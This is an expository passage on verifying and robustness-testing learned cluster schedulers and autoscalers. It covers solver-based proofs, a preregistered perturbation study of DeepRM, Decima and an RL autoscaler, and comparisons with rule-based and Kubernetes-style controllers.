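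During Orca's ordinary training, its usual reward rose while the verifier's score fell, so average performance improved as compliance with these properties worsened. The later paper, *Canopy*, calls the graded score "quantitative certification" and keeps it at the center of the method.

### Proofs about handwritten rules

Solvers can analyze rules in much the same way. *A Performance Verification Methodology for Resource Allocation Heuristics* (Goel, Mikek and colleagues, 2023) describes Virelay, a framework in which an engineer writes a rule and a simple model of the system around it, and the solver chooses the workload. The solver can also build a second schedule for the same workload that doesn't have to follow the rule, and maximize the difference between the two schedules.

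One of the cases Goel and colleagues studied is the rule that runs the job with the least work remaining. The rule is optimal only if jobs can be interrupted and never stop to wait for a disk, and they removed both assumptions. With N jobs, the solver found workloads on which the rule's mean completion time was almost N times the best possible.

For example, suppose two short jobs each run for 1 second, wait 3 seconds for a disk and run for another second, while a third job needs 1,000 seconds without a break. After 2 seconds, both short jobs are waiting for the disk, so the rule starts the long one. It can't interrupt that job, so the short jobs finish after 1,003 and 1,004 seconds. A better scheduler leaves the processor idle for 2 seconds and finishes the short jobs after 5 and 6 seconds.

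| Scheduler | Completion times | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Least work remaining | 1,002, 1,003 and 1,004 s | 1,003 s |
| Two idle seconds first | 5, 6 and 1,006 s | 339 s |

The rule fails here because it never leaves a processor idle while a job is ready, whereas DeepRM learned to hold long jobs back.

Goel and colleagues also examined the load balancer in Linux, which moves tasks between processors. In version 6.8, they found a sequence in which one task keeps moving back and forth between two processors and gets less than 60% of the running time that other tasks get. This happens because processors rebalance at the same time without coordinating or recording where a task has just been. The failure depends on fine details of the workload, so ordinary benchmarks could easily miss it.

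For congestion control, Arun and colleagues built a similar tool, CCAC, in 2021. As Goel and colleagues describe it, CCAC gives a solver the controller's rule and a loose model of the network, then has it check properties such as whether the controller eventually uses any of the link. The model tracks how many bytes have entered and left the network. Computing the exact round-trip time from these totals requires dividing one unknown by another, which the solver can't handle, so CCAC allows a range of times that includes the true one. If a property holds in this looser model, it also holds under the exact calculation, but a violation the solver finds may be impossible in a real network.

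Proofs about rules are also limited by problem size. Goel and colleagues checked *work stealing*, in which an idle processor takes a task from another's queue, with at most four processors and nine tasks. The solver's worst-case ratio, 2 − 1/(number of processors), matched a known theorem, which gave them confidence in larger cases. For some other rules, they applied the idea behind k-induction by using the solver to prove a fact about a few steps from any starting state, then extending it to longer runs by hand.

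### From one decision to a whole run

A property that covers endless runs can still allow poor performance. The proof that Aurora eventually slows down shows that, while losses stay high, it never goes five consecutive steps without reducing its sending rate. The property would still hold if Aurora repeatedly made four large increases followed by one tiny reduction.

Certifying most of a scheduler's decisions doesn't bound completion time. A policy certified on 99% of its decisions could still, with one wrong choice, put a 1,000-second job ahead of 99 one-second jobs.

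Verifying a whole run, rather than a single decision, requires a copy of the network for every decision. With n neurons and t decisions, the worst case grows from 2^n to 2^(tn). The proof also needs a model of everything that can happen between decisions, such as new arrivals and failures. Canopy's 2024 version leaves out properties of action sequences for this reason. Wu and colleagues extended vegas to several decisions by following each possible order of choices, but with ten runnable stages at each step, five decisions can produce 100,000 orders.

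In the simplest setting, proving the right property of single decisions would be enough to bound the mean completion time. Suppose a verifier proved that a scheduler never picks a job more than d seconds longer than another waiting job. If there is one machine, no job is interrupted and all n jobs are present at the start, then by the pair-counting argument used earlier for errors in length estimates, the mean is at most (n − 1)d/2 seconds above the best possible. For 100 jobs and d = 2, that is 99 seconds.

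None of the tools above has proved this property for DeepRM or Decima, and the bound would not apply to jobs that arrive over time. Scully and colleagues' bound for preemptive shortest job first does cover whole runs with random arrivals.

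## Preregistered tests of cluster schedulers and autoscalers

No verifier can yet bound how a learned scheduler performs over a whole run, so researchers have to measure its performance by running it. They must choose a comparator, a metric and the size of each perturbation, and if they choose after seeing the results, they can reach almost any verdict. Khilji and colleagues avoided this by *preregistering* their tests. Before any perturbed run, they recorded every choice and the result they expected in a timestamped document.

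Reinforcement learning has hardly reached production clusters after a decade of research. The usual explanation is that learned policies perform poorly with the stale readings and shifting workloads of real systems. If so, a learned policy should perform worse than a rule-based one under those conditions.

### Nine predictions

Khilji and colleagues tested DeepRM, Decima and an autoscaler from *Horizontal and vertical scaling of container-based applications using reinforcement learning* (Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini, 2019). The autoscaler can change both the number of copies of a program and the resources each copy gets. The tested version uses a table instead of a neural network. It sorts its measurements into buckets, looks up an action for the current bucket, and keeps updating the table while it runs.

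Each system's released code includes rule-based policies, and one of these served as the main comparator.

| Learned system | Rule-based comparator | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRM | A version of the Tetris packing rule | Mean slowdown |
| Rossi autoscaler | A bare threshold rule | Total cost |
| Decima | A fixed division of executors among jobs | Mean job completion time |

For each system, the researchers predicted that the learned policy would do worse than the rule under each of three perturbations:

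- **Delayed measurements.** Both policies act on old readings. The autoscaler's were 10 seconds old, a figure based on the slower measurements in Google's Borg clusters.
- **Heavy-tailed workloads.** Very long jobs become much more common. In the exponential distribution that simulators often use, about one job in 22,000 is more than ten times the mean length. In the Pareto distribution used here for DeepRM and the autoscaler, it is about one in 160. For Decima, the researchers gave more weight to large jobs like those in a production log.
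- **Small adversarial changes.** A single gradient step moves the inputs of DeepRM or Decima by up to 0.05. The autoscaler's table has no gradient, so its attack pushes readings into the wrong bucket.

The first two perturbations affected both policies. The attack changed only what the learned policy read, while the rule still read the true state.

### Paired runs and multiple tests

Each comparison used 30 pairs of runs. Within a pair, both policies faced the same jobs or, for the autoscaler, the same stretch of a longer workload. The result of a pair is

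d = comparator's result − learned policy's result

Lower is better on all three metrics, so a positive d means the learned policy performed better. Pairing removes much of the chance variation from which jobs were drawn, because a set of jobs that adds 50 to both results leaves d unchanged.

The researchers used a *sign-flip test* to check whether an average difference could be due to chance. If neither policy were better, each d would be as likely to be negative as positive. The test therefore flips the signs at random 100,000 times and counts how often the resulting average is at least as extreme as the real one. When one policy wins all 30 pairs, only about one in a billion combinations of signs matches the real average.

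With nine tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 37% if the tests were independent. The *Holm–Bonferroni correction* limits this chance to 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8 and so on, stopping at the first that isn't below its threshold.

### Reproducing the original results

Khilji and colleagues first ran each system without perturbations to check that it behaved like the published one, because a perturbation test reveals little if it doesn't. DeepRM had a mean slowdown of 36.5, compared with 61.0 for the packing rule, and its results under the original settings matched the original ones. The autoscaler matched all six of its published figures to within 0.4%.

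The autoscaler passed only when it could keep learning. A copy with its table frozen had a cost of 608.9 units, about three times the 204.1 of the version that updates its table. Under delay, the frozen copy did worse than the threshold rule by 234 units, while the learning version did better by 965. The researchers used the learning version because the published autoscaler learns while it runs, so its result under delay includes whatever it learned during the test.

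Decima did not pass so cleanly. Its published advantage of 21% shrank to 3.0% in the released simulator, against a different comparator.

### Seven of the nine predictions failed

The table gives the learned policy's average lead over its comparator. A negative number means that the rule did better, as predicted.

| System | No perturbation | Delayed measurements | Heavy-tailed workload | Adversarial changes |
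|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM (slowdown) | +24.5 | +195.7 | +91.8 | +23.6 |
| Rossi autoscaler (cost) | −85.8 | +965.1 | −106.0 | −91.0 |
| Decima (completion time) | +3.0% | +716,396 | +8,044 | +2,001 |

*Decima's leads under perturbation are in the simulator's time units.*

Both successful predictions concern the autoscaler, which was already behind the threshold rule on all 30 stretches before any perturbation. The registered criterion was which policy finished ahead, and that is not always the policy the perturbation hurt less. The prediction for the attack on DeepRM therefore counts as failed, even though the attack made DeepRM slightly worse and could not affect the rule.

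Readers therefore need the first column to interpret the others. Delay hurt the rules more than it hurt DeepRM or the autoscaler. Heavy tails widened DeepRM's lead but put the autoscaler another 20 units behind. The attack slightly worsened the performance of both DeepRM and the autoscaler.

Most of DeepRM's lead under delay came from how the simulator handled outdated choices. When such a choice could no longer be carried out, the simulator did nothing in that step, and the packing rule lost 68.6% of its steps this way. When the simulator instead started the first waiting job that fitted, DeepRM still led, but its lead fell by 63%, to about 72.

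Decima's result for heavy-tailed workloads is the weakest of the nine. Decima won only 16 of the 30 pairs, and a few large wins produced the positive average. The corrected p-value is 0.033 for a one-sided test in the direction of the observed result, but about 0.066 for a two-sided test.

### Flipped decisions with little effect

The attack changed DeepRM's most probable action in 69.8% of states but reduced its lead over the packing rule only from 24.5 to 23.6. The rule's slowdown stayed at 61.0, so DeepRM's must have risen from 36.5 to about 37.4, an increase of about 2.5%. Similarly, the attack flipped the autoscaler's decision in 20.9% of steps but raised its cost by only about 5 units. For Decima, the attack lowered the probability of the targeted action from 0.341 to 0.279, and Decima kept a small lead.

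One possible explanation is that when several waiting jobs are alike, picking the wrong one makes little difference, just as swapping the two 10-second jobs in the earlier queue changed nothing. If so, DeepRM should be more vulnerable when it has fewer jobs to choose from, because fewer of the alternatives would be harmless.

Khilji and colleagues tested this with an *ablation*, an experiment that removes part of a system to see what it contributes. They trained versions of DeepRM whose input included 10, 3 or 1 of the waiting jobs. The 3-job version still scheduled well, and the attack did not detectably worsen its slowdown. The small measured difference from the 10-job version was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The 1-job version never scheduled well enough to test.

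The ablation neither supports redundancy nor rules it out. The attack's effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero with both 10 and 3 jobs, which makes a difference between the two hard to detect.

DeepRM can start several jobs in the same timestep, so another possible explanation is that some flips only change the order in which it picks them. The ablation did not test this. For example, if DeepRM would normally pick job A and then job B, and the attack makes it pick B and then A, its first choice has flipped but both jobs still start at the same time. This can happen with three visible jobs as easily as with ten. Comparing the sets of jobs started in each timestep, instead of the individual choices, would show how many flips are of this kind.

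The results would also fit the earlier suggestion that training gives DeepRM wide margins where mistakes would seriously hurt performance. An adversary that looked for harmful actions and planned several steps ahead, like those trained against congestion controllers, might cause more damage with changes of the same size.

The result did not hold when the researchers raised the limit on each change from 0.05 to 0.2, and DeepRM's run never finished. They had judged 0.2 to be outside the realistic range and excluded it from the results, but never finishing is a worse failure than any shown in the table.

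DeepRM kept its lead over the packing rule even though only DeepRM received false readings. This is good evidence that the attack is weak, but it doesn't show that DeepRM is more robust than the packing rule, which also depends on its readings and might do badly if they were false. CCLab's comparison of congestion controllers is more informative about relative robustness because it corrupts the same signal for both kinds of policy.

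### Why the threshold rule oscillates

The autoscaler's 965-unit lead under delay is the largest reversal in the study, and it comes mostly from a collapse in the threshold rule's performance. Old readings can cause such a collapse, as a simple example shows.

Suppose a program needs five servers to run at 50% utilization. A rule checks the utilization reading every 2 seconds, adding a server if the reading is above 50% and removing one if it is below. The program starts with four servers, which run at 62.5%. If the readings are fresh, the rule adds one server and then makes no more changes.

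If the readings are 10 seconds old, the rule behaves as follows:

1. It keeps reading 62.5% for six checks in a row and adds a server each time, which brings the total to ten.
2. The readings then begin to show the extra servers, and the rule starts to remove them.
3. By the time it is back at five, it is still reading the low utilization of ten servers, so it continues to remove them.
4. It reaches one server, which now faces 2.5 times the work it can handle. Eventually the readings catch up and the cycle starts again.

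In Khilji and colleagues' simulation, the threshold rule swung between its lowest and highest permitted number of servers in the same way, and load repeatedly rose to about three times capacity. The rule was still competitive when its readings were 2 seconds old but fell far behind when they were at least 5 seconds old.

### A Kubernetes-style controller

Operators would not normally run such a bare rule. Khilji and colleagues therefore built a controller to the specification of the Kubernetes autoscaler and repeated the tests. It checks every 15 seconds and calculates how many servers it needs:

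new number = current number × measured utilization / target utilization, rounded up

With four servers at 62.5% and a target of 50%, the controller calculates a new total of exactly five. It also tolerates small deviations and waits 300 seconds, as described earlier.

| Condition | Autoscaler's lead over the bare threshold rule | Autoscaler's lead over the Kubernetes-style controller |
|---|---|---|
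| No perturbation | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| 10-second delay | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| Heavy-tailed workload | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Adversarial changes | −91.0 | −36.8 |

Changing the comparator cut the autoscaler's lead under delay by a factor of about 42. In the other three conditions, the Kubernetes-style controller won.

The Kubernetes-style controller outperforms the bare rule only under delay, where its cost is about 942 units lower. Without delay, its cost is about 54 units higher, presumably because it keeps spare servers for longer. An operator who uses it accepts a small, steady increase in cost to avoid a rare collapse, and a benchmark without delay would show only the increase.

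In this configuration, delay still hurt the learned autoscaler less than the Kubernetes-style controller. The learned autoscaler trailed by 31.6 units without delay and led by 23.0 units with it.

That result depends on the controller's settings. Khilji and colleagues tried targets from 40% to 70%, with and without the 300-second wait. Even under delay, the controller beat the autoscaler at every target of 60% or more, and at 50% without the wait. The autoscaler never led by more than 62 units across the eight configurations.

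The researchers attribute the controller's stability to the wait and to its tolerance for small deviations. But removing the wait did not bring back the collapse at any target, so the wait can't be essential. The 15-second interval may matter more because it is longer than the delay, so each reading can already reflect the previous change. The rule in the example, by contrast, made six decisions on the same old information.

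*ScaleBench* (Wang, Alam and Ullah, 2026) compared autoscalers on a real cluster by running an online shop under a 36-minute workload based on Wikipedia traffic and counting the requests that took longer than half a second. The Kubernetes autoscaler exceeded this limit for 1.0% of requests with a target of 50%, and for 4.7% with a target of 80%. PBScaler, which uses a learned model to predict violations and a search to set the number of servers, exceeded it for 29.5%. A learned autoscaler could thus look better or worse depending on the target set for the Kubernetes autoscaler it is compared with. The test covered only one program and one workload on two small virtual machines, and it included no deliberate perturbation.

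### How the cost metric hides instability

The autoscaler's penalty is a weighted sum, with 90% of the weight on missed performance targets, 9% on resources and 1% on configuration changes. Without perturbation, the learned autoscaler made about 1,500 changes in each stretch of the workload, compared with 56 for the threshold rule. At a 1% weight, this difference barely affects the total. When Khilji and colleagues raised the weight on changes to 30%, the threshold rule's lead grew from under 100 units to 487.

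None of the weights tried changed which policy won in any condition. But an operator for whom each change is slow or risky would judge the two policies very differently from one who reads only the published cost.

### Decima's 21% and 3.0%

Mao and colleagues measured Decima's 21% advantage over a fair-sharing rule on a real Spark cluster, with batches of 20 jobs. The rule gives each job a number of executors based on its total work, and they tuned it separately for each experiment. The released code contains a simulator but not the testbed, and its standard evaluation includes only simpler rules. Outsiders therefore can't use the code to check the published figure.

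Khilji and colleagues trained Decima with the released code and found that it beat the fixed division of executors by 3.0%. The comparator and the environment both differ from those behind the original 21%, so this result doesn't show that the original figure was wrong. They trained for 10,000 epochs, while Mao and colleagues report at least 50,000 iterations for every experiment. If the two units are the same, the retrained Decima also had at most a fifth of the original training.

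Khilji and colleagues tested whether a better rule would overturn the result by writing one that accounts for dependencies and favors the job with the least work remaining. Decima beat this rule in all four conditions, by about 140,000 time units without perturbation, 1.8 million under delay, 410,000 with heavy tails and 150,000 under attack.

Their figures suggest that this rule is the weaker comparator, although they describe it as the stronger one. Decima's lead over it was larger than its lead over the fixed division under every perturbation, so this rule must have had longer completion times than the fixed division. Mao and colleagues' experiments suggest a reason. On their cluster, giving every available executor to the shortest job did worse than simple fair sharing, because many jobs can't use that many executors efficiently. The tuned fair-sharing rule came closest to Decima in those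 experiments, but nobody has yet tested it under these perturbations.

Whether Decima wins also depends on the size of the delay. At the registered delay, the highest for which the simulator is calibrated, Decima beat the fixed division in all 30 pairs, with completion times 24% to 40% shorter. At a quarter of that delay, the fixed division won 24 of the 30 pairs, by 13,305 time units on average. Khilji and colleagues had committed in advance to report any such reversal. They found no rounding error behind it, but each delay setting used its own random draw, so the results do not form a smooth curve.

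### Ordinary changes in workload

Decima fell behind the best scheduling rule when jobs arrived faster than they had in training. Mao and colleagues found that more varied training largely prevented this.

| Policy, tested on jobs arriving every 45 seconds | Mean job completion time |
|---|---|
| Decima, trained on the same arrival rate | 65.4 s |
| Decima, trained on many rates and told the current one | 76.6 s |
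| Decima, trained on many rates | 82.3 s |
| Tuned fair-sharing rule | 91.2 s |
| Decima, trained on arrivals every 75 seconds | 104.8 s |

Decima trained on many rates took 26% longer on this workload than the specialist did, or 17% longer when given the current rate. Results varied widely, with spreads of 24 to 38 seconds around the means.

Other changes mattered less. When Mao and colleagues trained Decima with one-fifteenth as many jobs as in the test, its mean job completion time was about 8% longer than when training matched the test. Training with one-tenth as many executors made it 3% longer. A version trained without estimates of task durations still beat the best rule, because a job's structure and number of tasks also indicate how much work it involves.

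However, a policy trained only on batches of jobs that arrive together learned to put off the large ones. That works when the batch ends, but with a steady stream of arrivals the large jobs can wait forever. Above 65% load, this policy did worse than the tuned rule.

Liu, Chen and Zhao (2021), in *Towards A Robust Meta-Reinforcement Learning-Based Scheduling Framework for Time Critical Tasks*, examined what happens immediately after a workload changes and how long a policy takes to recover. In their simulated cluster, a task misses its deadline if its slowdown exceeds 3. They measured the immediate damage as

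|slowdown after the change − slowdown before| / slowdown before

As the workload increased, the rise in slowdown ranged from about 50% to more than 250% for ordinary reinforcement learning. A 250% rise would take a slowdown from 2 to 7, well past the deadline.

Their remedy is *meta-learning*, which trains a policy to adapt quickly. It repeats two steps over many simulated workloads:

1. Starting from the shared weights θ, update a copy on one workload to get θ′.
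2. Test θ′ on further data, and adjust θ so that the next such update works better.

A few more updates should make the finished θ good at a new workload, though it need not be the best policy for any single one. Under heavy load, the meta-learned scheduler missed 5.2% of deadlines, compared with 15% to 33% for four ordinary learned schedulers. It adapted in about 4,400 training iterations, while the others needed about 8,400 to 15,000. A later article on the same approach, *Robustness challenges in Reinforcement Learning based time-critical cloud resource scheduling* (2023), defines robustness as retraining time and reports that 97% to 98.5% of tasks met their deadlines.

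These results show large differences between learned schedulers, but the 2021 tables include no rule-based scheduler for comparison. Slowdown rises under any scheduler when more work arrives, so part of the 250% may reflect a busier cluster. Fast retraining helps only if the operator can retrain safely, because the scheduler keeps making decisions while it adapts.

### Learned schedulers in production

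Khilji and colleagues conclude that their tests neither confirm the usual explanation for why learned policies are not used in production nor show that the policies would work there. They blame research incentives, which reward gains over whichever baseline is convenient. Three systems published in 2016 and 2019 are a small sample for a claim about a whole field, and two of them, DeepRM and Decima, come from overlapping groups of researchers.

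They also argue that their comparisons hold despite the simulators' omissions, because both policies face the same simulated conditions. This is true only if the omissions affect both policies equally. Mao and colleagues found that a policy trained in a simulator without the delay of moving executors between jobs would move them too often. Similarly, a simulator that understates the overhead of reconfiguration would overstate the relative performance of an autoscaler that makes 27 times as many changes as its comparator.

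Production clusters do use machine learning, but usually in a limited role. Google's Autopilot combines statistics on recent use with a learned recommender, within a handwritten framework. Asenov and colleagues keep the existing scheduler and train only its scoring weights, citing the safety of reinforcement learning in production as a consideration.

*Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (Liu, Lin et al., 2025) reviews work on scheduling in computing and industry. A later revision extended its search to August 2026. The review identifies four learned systems in documented routine use, all in factories, where they schedule product assembly, photolithography, naphtha cracking and semiconductor production. At Lenovo, the system covers 43 assembly lines in four plants, and human planners can review and change its schedules. The photolithography system produces a learned schedule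 and a rule-based one in parallel and selects between them. The review lists Decima only as a testbed experiment. Because the review did not select studies in order to count deployments, other learned schedulers may be in use.

Khilji and colleagues document no attack on a learned scheduler in production. They use adversarial research mainly as a model of everyday noise, delay and changing demand. The lack of documented attacks in their study is weak evidence that such schedulers are safe, because attackers have had few of them to target and a user who used an attack to move up slightly in a queue might never be noticed.
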